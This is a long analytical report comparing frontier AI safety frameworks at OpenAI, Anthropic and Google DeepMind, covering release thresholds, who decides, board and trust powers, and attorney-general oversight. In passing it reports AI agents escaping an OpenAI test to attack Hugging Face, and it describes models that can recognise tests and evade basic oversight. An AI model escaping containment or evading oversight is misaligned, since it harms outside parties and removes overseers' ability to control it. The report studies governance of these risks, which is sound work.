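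If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own a long way and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. When one unprotected model is already available, a second with weak safeguards may seem to add little risk. The second could still add risk if it were easier to use, more widely available or better at the particular task, because it could then help someone the first would not have helped.

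OpenAI judges all of this itself. It limits how far its safeguards may fall but requires nobody's approval. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report when an argument about competitors plays a major role in a release. It is hard to say which arrangement would give more protection if both companies kept their promises, but Anthropic's is the better check because somebody other than the executives has to agree.

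An OpenAI executive may never need the clause, because other developers' models are already one of the four things SAG weighs in every decision about safeguards. SAG could therefore conclude that a model's safeguards are sufficient partly because a competitor's model has made the world more dangerous. OpenAI's requirements would not have changed, so it would have no change to acknowledge. OpenAI does not explain how this ordinary weighing differs from the clause, and that is a more serious weakness than anything in the three conditions.

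### Outside opinions

Every outside check that OpenAI promises is optional. It will work with outside testers "when available and feasible" if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper tests. It will arrange for outsiders to attack the safeguards if it thinks this is warranted and good testers exist, and it "may" seek this in particular for models above High. SAG "may opt" to ask independent experts for their opinions on the evidence. In the later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI again writes that it "may" seek outside advice on whether safeguards are sufficient.

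An independent expert opinion to SAG is the closest thing to external review in these documents. OpenAI's expert would comment before SAG makes its recommendation, when the comment could still change the outcome. This is an advantage over Anthropic's process, in which the reviewer receives the report after the executives have approved it. But OpenAI describes the opinion as only one part of the evidence, doesn't promise to publish it and, unlike Anthropic, doesn't set rules about the reviewer's independence.

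Most importantly, the framework gives nobody outside OpenAI's management the right to demand such an opinion. OpenAI's own advisory group decides whether to seek one, whereas Anthropic's Trust can request a review of any Risk Report.

### The halt at Critical

Version 2's strictest rule applies at the Critical level. For all three kinds of ability, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This goes further than the rule at High, which mainly governs release. A dangerous enough model can do harm before it is released, for instance if someone steals it or it acts on its own.

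A model reaches the Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon without human help once it has the right equipment. It reaches the threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

OpenAI's two tests for self-improvement are an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists and progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At that pace, an advance that took about 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the normal pace, so OpenAI's halt would probably come later. Until then, OpenAI's specific guideline for a model at High in self-improvement requires only the security controls, with no safeguards against misuse.

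OpenAI's halt requires no finding that a catastrophe is likely and does not depend on what competitors do, though the clause about less careful developers could later weaken the required safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent, since its promises to delay depend on the state of competition between developers. On paper, this is the clearest way in which OpenAI's rule is tougher than Anthropic's.

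But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its own standard. OpenAI does not have to publish the standard, get outside approval or wait for any minimum period, so the executives could meet this condition in an afternoon if they had a document ready. They would still have to apply safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but SAG and Leadership would again judge whether the safeguards do so. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether "further development" means all training of the model or only the work that makes it more dangerous.

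In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It seems not to have done so. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in August 2026, the company paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had declared that Astra had reached Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

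OpenAI's promise to halt does not appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law. California requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, so it is doubtful whether that duty covers a promise made only in the other document.

### Who can change the rule

SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Under the standard decision-making process in Appendix B, the chief executive or his delegate then decides. OpenAI does not require board approval for these changes, whereas Anthropic does for changes to its own policy. OpenAI promises to send material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and to publish its reasons within 30 days. It makes neither promise for the Preparedness Framework, which contains the decision rule.

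A revision can remove an entire risk category, as OpenAI did with persuasion in Version 2. Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI tracked whether a model could become dangerously persuasive, with a Critical level at which it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. When it dropped the category, OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm and often needed a response from society as a whole. It said it would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

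Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument entirely unconvincing. He accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He also put the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, which called it coherent but "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a topic for research.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A developer can reasonably say that it doesn't yet know how to measure a risk, and version 2 lists research topics for such abilities, but OpenAI left persuasion off that list too. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI again treats harmful manipulation as a risk, but it calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. SAG therefore has no persuasion threshold to apply and no decision to make about whether the safeguards against persuasion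 are sufficient.

### The test case under OpenAI's rules

Suppose OpenAI built the model that can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. It would meet the High threshold, which covers meaningful help to anyone with a basic technical background. Staff would have to write a Safeguards Report, and an honest report would describe how their colleagues keep getting past the refusals and monitoring.

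SAG would see the evidence before Monday. This is an advantage over Anthropic's rules, under which a launch between two Risk Reports can miss the formal steps for gathering internal criticism. SAG would presumably find the safeguards insufficient and recommend the two months of extra work, or a release to a few vetted scientists in the meantime.

The chief executive could reject that recommendation on Sunday evening. He thinks the staff are too cautious, so he could conclude that the safeguards already sufficiently minimize the risk. Because he is not asking for a lower standard, he would not have to invoke the clause about less careful competitors, which requires a public acknowledgement. If SAG's chair anticipated this and tried to delay the meeting, the chief executive could decide without SAG.

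The staff could report a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate such reports. But they would struggle to identify the violation, because they disagree with the chief executive about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the framework gives him the final decision on that. A numerical limit would have helped them, and the 2023 rule might have too if the model had still scored high after safeguards.

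Employees can ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information, so they would probably find out that he had overruled his advisers, but they could not stop him. Anthropic's officer could stop the launch by refusing to sign, at least until the chief executive found a replacement. At OpenAI, the model would go out on Monday unless the board heard about the dispute and stepped in.

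## Google DeepMind's written rule: an unnamed governance function and an "acceptable level" of risk

On paper, Google DeepMind's rule is harder for an executive to get around than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind can release a model that has crossed a threshold to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, and the rule includes no provision for executives to proceed without that finding. But the company doesn't identify this function, which might be a committee of safety specialists or the chief executive.

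The rule is in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, a 20-page document that Google published on April 17, 2026. In late September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on the company's list.

### Seven thresholds

Google's main thresholds are its five Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards could heighten the risk of severe harm. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first of these if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

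In April Google added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant but not severe". One covers the same four kinds of weapon. The other, "stealth and situational awareness", covers a model that can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the lower thresholds because they start safeguards work earlier, but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm from weapons differs from severe harm. The difference matters because only a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) needs a safety case. OpenAI at least puts figures on severe harm.

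### From early warning to approval

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google's staff run "early warning evaluations" to measure how close it is to each threshold. They give the model extra software and computing power so that the results also cover systems people are likely to build with it later. If the model reaches the alert threshold just below a CCL, they analyse the risk, consult experts inside and outside the company "as needed", and draw up a response plan.

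Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google DeepMind judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the alert came too early, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by changing the criteria for warnings.

Google repeats the full assessment for an updated model only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the earlier risk. It treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model. These rules avoid pointless work on minor updates, but Google also doesn't specify who decides whether an update needs a new assessment, so the people who want to ship it may have a say in that decision.

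Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, staff build safeguards against that particular danger, which may include rewards for outsiders who report flaws. They attack these safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and repeat these steps until they have something ready to submit. At a critical capability level (CCL), they must add a safety case. For a biological threat, this might combine how often the model refuses dangerous requests with evidence that attackers rarely get past the refusals.

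The governance function then decides before the release, so its review, unlike Anthropic's Risk Reports, is tied to the release. If later incidents materially change the safety case, staff must submit the new version to the same function. But Google does not promise in the framework to publish the safety case or show it to an outside reviewer.

Google can skip the capability tests for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only after the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This exception is sensible because it doesn't rely on the untested model being below a threshold.

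### Misuse, AI research and internal use

The requirements depend on the kind of threshold the model has reached:

| | Misuse (CCLs and the weapons TCL) | AI research (CCLs) | Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that need approval | External releases | External releases and high-risk internal uses | External releases and high-risk internal uses |
| Safety case | Only at a CCL | Yes | No |
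| Competitors' models among the listed factors for deployment risk | Yes | No | No |
| Recommended security level | 2+ at a CCL | 3 or 4 | None |

Google considers background checks and access limits enough to guard against misuse by its own employees, so it requires no further misuse safeguards for internal use. For AI research risks, it requires approval before employees use a model for high-risk work, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage without leaving the company.

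The previous version, 3.0, covered "large scale" internal use instead. The new wording can cover a small but dangerous project that the old wording would have missed. But Google now has to judge which uses are dangerous, and it doesn't name who will do so.

The threshold for accelerating research has become harder to apply. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) set it at a model that could significantly speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as its example and covered any model that "can or has been used" to do so. Since version 3.0, the framework has given no figure and has required that the model already have been used to accelerate progress. Google could therefore reach the threshold only after months of the internal use that the rule is meant to control.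 The alert and stealth thresholds may trigger a review sooner, but both also depend on Google's judgement.

Google periodically assesses models at the stealth threshold and adds safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable without them. It can also accept the risk because the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is reasonable in principle, since a capable model with no inclination to resist its developers may be safe. But a model reaches this threshold because it may be able to recognise its surroundings and get past basic oversight, and such a model is also more likely to notice a test and behave well during it. The GovAI post calls the threshold's definition "notably vague" and suggests this is the most important of the lower thresholds to get right.

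None of these rules requires Google to have deployment safeguards in place before it develops a model further. The only condition on further development concerns security, and Google can relax it in several ways. Google has made no equivalent to OpenAI's weak promise to halt development at its Critical level.

### What makes a risk acceptable

Google DeepMind lists five kinds of consideration for a model that people might misuse:

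- how well the safeguards work;
- how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do, including the chance that the model improves or that somebody defeats the safeguards later;
- how widely the company will release the model;
- what other companies' public models can do, and how well their safeguards work;
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and how serious the results were.

These factors are reasonable. The scale of a release clearly matters, for example, and in September Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Google writes that the assessment "could" take account of these factors, so the assessment can leave one out. Google also gives none of them a weight, so a good result on another factor can always make up for a poor result on the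 first.

The final test is whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm from the release "to an acceptable level". Google gives no figure for that level and no example of a risk that would exceed it. The standard is as circular as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", and its wording is less demanding because it does not require Google to minimize anything.

Competitors' models can greatly change the result of this test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack would have a 1% chance of happening each year in a world without generative AI. A competitor then releases a capable model with weak safeguards, which raises the chance to 3%. Google's model would raise it further, to 3.2%.

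Google decides whether its model has crossed the misuse threshold by comparing it with a world that has no generative AI, so the competitor's product doesn't affect the result. But Google may take that product into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the release then appears to add only 0.2 percentage points. Even if that figure is correct, ten developers could each add 0.2 points on the same reasoning, for a total of two points.

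Anthropic and OpenAI make similar allowances for competitors, but in some cases Anthropic needs approval from its board and Trust, and OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgement. Google considers competitors' models in every misuse decision and doesn't require approval or disclosure for doing so. Its example assumes that the competitor's safeguards are less effective than its own. That would stop Google from copying the weakest developer exactly if it were a condition, but it is only an illustration.

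Google also applies what it calls proportionality: a safeguard should be in proportion to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Balancing safety with innovation goes beyond spending more effort on larger dangers, because it allows a safeguard's expense, and any delay or loss of usefulness it causes in the product, to influence whether the remaining risk is judged acceptable. An executive who thinks two more months of safety work would be disproportionate could therefore cite this rule to defend an early release.

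Google admits that these assessments are often partly subjective. Two competent people could therefore read the same safety case and disagree, and the result would then depend on which of them has the authority to decide.

### Security levels that Google can set aside

Security seems more definite, because Google recommends a numbered level for each CCL. The numbers come from RAND, a research institute that has described how well different protections would prevent the theft of a model's weights. In April Google raised its recommendation for the three misuse thresholds from level 2 to its own "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. The GovAI post rightly counts this as a real improvement.

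Yet the framework allows Google to proceed without reaching the recommended security level if it judges that its present security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google can also proceed if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, since published weights don't need protection from theft. Separately, Google may lower the recommendation itself if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

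Google argues that protecting one model achieves little if thieves can easily steal an equally capable one elsewhere. It therefore describes level 4, its recommendation for a model that can automate AI research, as something the whole field must adopt. The argument is correct, but if every developer waited for the others, nobody would reach level 4.

The comparison with other models used to be narrower. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it might adjust its recommendations if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 dropped that condition and refers instead to public models with weaker security, so another company's poor security is now enough reason for Google to relax its recommendations.

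### The councils that Google used to name

Google devotes three sentences to governance in version 3.1. It says it has a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure, that it has assigned responsibilities at all levels of the organisation, and that legal, compliance and safety staff carry out reviews with "escalation procedures". It names no committee or job title. As the GovAI post points out, this leaves open who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, and what happens when teams disagree. It is also unclear which company is meant, because the document now refers to Google where earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind.

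This short section is an addition, since version 3.0 had no governance section. But Google was more specific in 2025. In version 2.0, it wrote that response plans would go for review and approval to bodies "such as" three councils:

- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, which would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework;
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council;
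- the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

Naming the councils gave outsiders somewhere to direct their questions, but Google joined the names with "and/or", so it did not promise that any particular council would review a plan. The safety case comes closest to a decision on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and Google left it to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body". Google has therefore never said in the framework exactly who makes that decision.

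The councils' names disappeared in version 3.0, in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing that version for Google, called it the company's "most comprehensive approach yet". The change log in version 3.1 lists the April 2026 changes but gives only a date for version 3.0, so a reader has to compare the documents to notice the removal. The councils may well still exist, but the framework no longer gives them any role.

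Google DeepMind weakened and then dropped a promise to pause over the same period. In version 1.0, it wrote that if a model reached its warning thresholds before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the critical capability level without safeguards. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one. They still forbid an external release until the governance function approves it, so a model should not be released externally before its safeguards are ready, but Google no longer describes what happens if it cannot get them ready.

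Version 1.0 also contained an early attempt at a measurable standard. At the second of its three levels of added protection, developers would set a maximum number of incidents in advance and could release the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards would keep incidents within that limit. Google called these levels illustrative and had not yet decided which dangers required which level, so it was never bound by them.

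Other changes made the rule stricter. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before a model became generally available, but since version 3.0 smaller external releases have needed it too. Version 3.1 also removes the words "for example" that introduced version 3.0's conditions for accepting risk, so those conditions are now the full test.

### The Launch Review forum

The best evidence of who approves releases in practice is in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI work. The report states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Other forums review the products that Google builds on those models.

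The forum is therefore probably the "appropriate governance function", or part of it, but Google doesn't make that connection, and the report came out two months before version 3.1. The report also omits the details needed to judge the forum's independence: who sits on it, who appoints and chairs it, whether it votes, and whether an executive can overrule it. The forum would be a strong check if it were made up of safety specialists with a veto, but if the head of the company chaired it with the product team in the room, it would mostly record his decision.

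In the same report, Google describes an AGI Futures Council made up of its senior managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company. The council gives "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Google does not describe any role for the council in approving releases.

Google has since reorganised its AI work. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to a strategic role as chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took the lead under pressure to deliver results quickly. Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90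 people from DeepMind to the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models.

The move could also have the opposite effect, because the team would no longer answer to the executives who build the models. But its new managers have their own reasons to prefer good news about Google's products. Because the framework names neither the team nor the chief executive, Google did not need to amend it for either change, and nobody outside the company can tell whether either one affected release decisions.

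### Google's case for internal judgement

The GovAI post concludes that version 3.1 is a meaningful improvement but "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google says outside parties may take part where appropriate, but doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information. The post favors Google committing to outside input in defined circumstances, as Anthropic has done for some of its Risk Reports.

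Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for keeping the rule loose. Research on these risks is at an early stage, so the company expects to change its approach as it learns. It also cannot always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need, so it prefers to choose them when the model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. A list of safeguards written in 2024 would have become outdated.

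Google also says in its *Progress Report* that it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from the independent evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It describes this work as a way "to ensure objective assessments", but these outsiders supply evidence, and Google still makes the decision.

Google's reasons explain why it doesn't fix its safeguards in advance, and perhaps why it gives no figure for acceptable risk, but not why it won't say who decides. A company doesn't need advances in the science of risk to name a committee, describe how it appoints the members, and state whether the chief executive can overrule them. Google could update this description after a reorganisation, since it has already revised the framework three times in two years. Anthropic and OpenAI both name the roles involved, so outsiders can criticise their arrangements.

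If a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, who are outside the company and might act on it. This is only an aim, and it applies once Google itself has concluded that the risk is unmitigated, so an executive who thinks the safeguards are adequate has nothing to report.

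Google's procedure for changing the framework is just as hard to assess. The company reviews the document at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any new version. Google promised an update every year in version 3.0 but promises only a review in version 3.1.

### The test case under Google's rules

A Google model that can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon would probably reach the CCL for weapons, which covers help to people with low to medium resources. Google might instead decide that the likely harm was significant but not severe, which would put the model at the lower threshold, where it would not need a safety case. Either way, staff would have to assess the residual risk, and the governance function would have to approve the release before Monday.

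The staff's successful attacks should count heavily against the safeguards, since the first factor on Google's list is how well the safeguards work. But the chief executive could reply that a competitor already sells a comparable model, and that Google's would add little risk if the competitor's safeguards are worse. He could also argue that a two-month delay would be out of proportion to the danger. Both arguments have grounds in Google's rule, and he would not have to announce either or take them to the board.

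Google's framework doesn't specify whether the staff who broke the safeguards may put their objections to the governance function in person, whether the chief executive sits on it, or who receives a dispute under the "escalation procedures". A dispute might go to someone more cautious than the chief executive or straight back to him. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to investigate employees' reports that the company has broken its rules, but Google's framework includes no such procedure.

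If the Launch Review forum is the governance function and its members do not depend on the chief executive, they could refuse approval and the model would not be released on Monday. That would be a stronger check than Anthropic's second signature. If the chief executive chairs the forum or can replace its members, he could approve the release himself and still comply with the framework.

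## Who can overrule the executives: boards, trusts and governments

A chief executive who has the last word under a safety policy still answers to a board, and the directors answer to whoever elects them. At OpenAI, a board committee can block a release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce that arrangement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors but has no general power over releases. Google has described no comparable arrangement at its parent company, Alphabet. Governments can overrule all three companies, though most new AI laws only require developers to keep their own commitments.

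### OpenAI's power to halt

OpenAI consists of two organisations. OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board.

This structure dates from October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. They then attached conditions to the new plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Jennings's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed,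 sets out Bonta's.

Both sets of terms let the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so it doesn't have to show that the chief executive broke the Preparedness Framework. The terms don't explicitly mention withdrawing a model that is already on sale, but the committee also oversees deployment and can require new safeguards at that stage.

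OpenAI also promised California a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This may be a stronger check than the power to halt a release, because OpenAI would have to ask for approval first and the committee wouldn't have to notice a problem in time to intervene. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as safety and security matters, so outsiders can't tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

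On safety and security, the terms also require the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. An executive could still argue that an early release would benefit humanity, and probably would, but can no longer legitimately object that a delay would cost investors money.

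Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. The agreements mainly prevent OpenAI from quietly taking those powers away.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI and California can end their agreement only if both consent in writing, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, and Delaware before making significant changes to its governance.

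The agreement protects the committee's power to halt a release, but it can't ensure that the committee uses that power when it should. If the committee ordered a halt and Altman released the model anyway, OpenAI would clearly have broken the agreement, and a judge could establish that without knowing anything about biological weapons or refusal rates. But if the committee approved a model that OpenAI's own safety staff considered dangerous, an attorney general would have a much weaker case. They would probably have to argue that the directors had neglected their duty to the mission, which is difficult when the directors can point to test results and a reasoned decision.

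The attorneys general might also not hear about a dispute. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, senior company staff meet the state's lawyers quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available twice a year. The memorandum provides for no regular meetings with the safety committee. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review matters such as a change of control or mission, not a risky release. The only parties to the memorandum are OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee who saw a breach would have to persuade a public official to act on it.

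### Who sits on the committee

In September 2024 the committee's four members were Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, according to The Verge Today. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

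Kolter and Christiano can read a technical argument about safeguards and spot what is missing. Neither has a vote on the company's board, but both may attend its meetings as observers, and Kolter is entitled to all the safety information its directors receive. Both states gave the nonprofit a year after the restructuring to add a second director who serves only on its board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement.

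The overlap between the boards is the main weakness. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, listed ten nonprofit directors in September, before Christiano joined. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board, including D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Those nine are supposed to scrutinise a business they help to run. The coalition counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, but The Verge Today listed only one of those six, D'Angelo, on the committee. His company's Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

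The committee's members are also part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff, so they probably have to rely on evidence prepared by the people whose work they are judging. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

OpenAI's nonprofit could make the committee's power much more useful by giving it two or three engineers who work only for the committee and can rerun a safeguard test. The company must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

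### Two delays and one unanswered question

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its questions before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee normally sees models before release.

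The two requested delays partly answer Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the delays concerned, how long they lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. As far as anyone outside knows, the committee has also never had to overcome resistance from the company. A company may readily accept a short delay in a quiet month but resist one when a rival is about to launch.

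Events in the summer of 2026 raise doubts about how much the committee hears. AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

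The committee's authority covers development as well as releases, so it could have ordered a stop. A part-time committee can prepare for a release because releases are scheduled. But an engineer can decide to restart a test without a board meeting, and a committee without staff is unlikely to learn of the decision in time.

### What Anthropic's Trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, that share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no vote on other shareholder matters.

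The Trust has no direct veto over a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The exception is a narrow veto in Anthropic's safety policy over decisions that rely heavily on competitors' models, and the board can amend that policy without the Trust's consent.

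The trustees' power over the board could still matter a great deal. If they thought the executives were reckless, they could remove the directors they had chosen and appoint others who would order a delay or replace the chief executive. That gives executives some reason to listen to the trustees. But replacing directors is a clumsy and disproportionate way to settle a disagreement about one model.

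The Trust is also slow to fill seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as of October 7. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since the director Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders: the chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and Yasmin Razavi. The company's rules let the chief executive break a tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote.

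For at least four months, the Trust was entitled to a majority of the board but didn't have one in practice. If its three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted against, Amodei could have decided the matter himself. He might have had to stand aside if he had a conflict of interest, but it isn't obvious that wanting to release his own company's model would count as one. The trustees could have removed this weakness at any time by filling the vacant seat.

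The trustees are more independent than most of OpenAI's committee. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect their own successors to one-year terms. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four are distinguished, but none has made a career of studying how AI models fail. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems right.

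Anthropic's founders limit the Trust's power. The founders' company holds a share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, which it uses to elect the directors the Trust does not choose. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, then people it is meant to restrain, including the chief executive, help decide whether it keeps its powers.

Investors are a smaller threat than critics feared. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law about this threat. Under the structure Anthropic filed in October, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders while most of the founders agree. If the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes, so investors could decide a close question. The founders' share disappears once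 the number of remaining founders, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that.

According to loops, Anthropic must warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but loops does not list ordinary releases among them. When loops wrote, the agreement that governs the Trust was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust can choose. The Trust's only publicly known actions are appointments, and it is not known to have removed a director or stopped a model.

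Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. They could lawfully give some weight to revenue lost to a delay, which OpenAI's directors may not do on safety questions.

### Alphabet's board

Alphabet's directors can overrule Google's executives, as any company's directors can. But neither Google's safety framework nor its latest progress report gives them the job of approving releases. The closest thing is the AGI Futures Council, which only offers advice.

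No trust or nonprofit oversees Alphabet's board. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, so they can choose the directors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks.

Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors work for the shareholders. They could still block a dangerous model, because a catastrophe would badly hurt the share price, but they would have to know about the danger. Nothing Google has published requires anyone to show the directors a safety case, or to tell them when the safety staff and the head of the laboratory disagree.

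### What the laws ask of a developer

The American state laws require developers to publish their rules and obey them. Europe's law goes some way towards requiring safeguards to be good enough and letting a public body judge whether they are.

| Law | Main duty | Who judges whether safeguards suffice |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
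| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | The developer |
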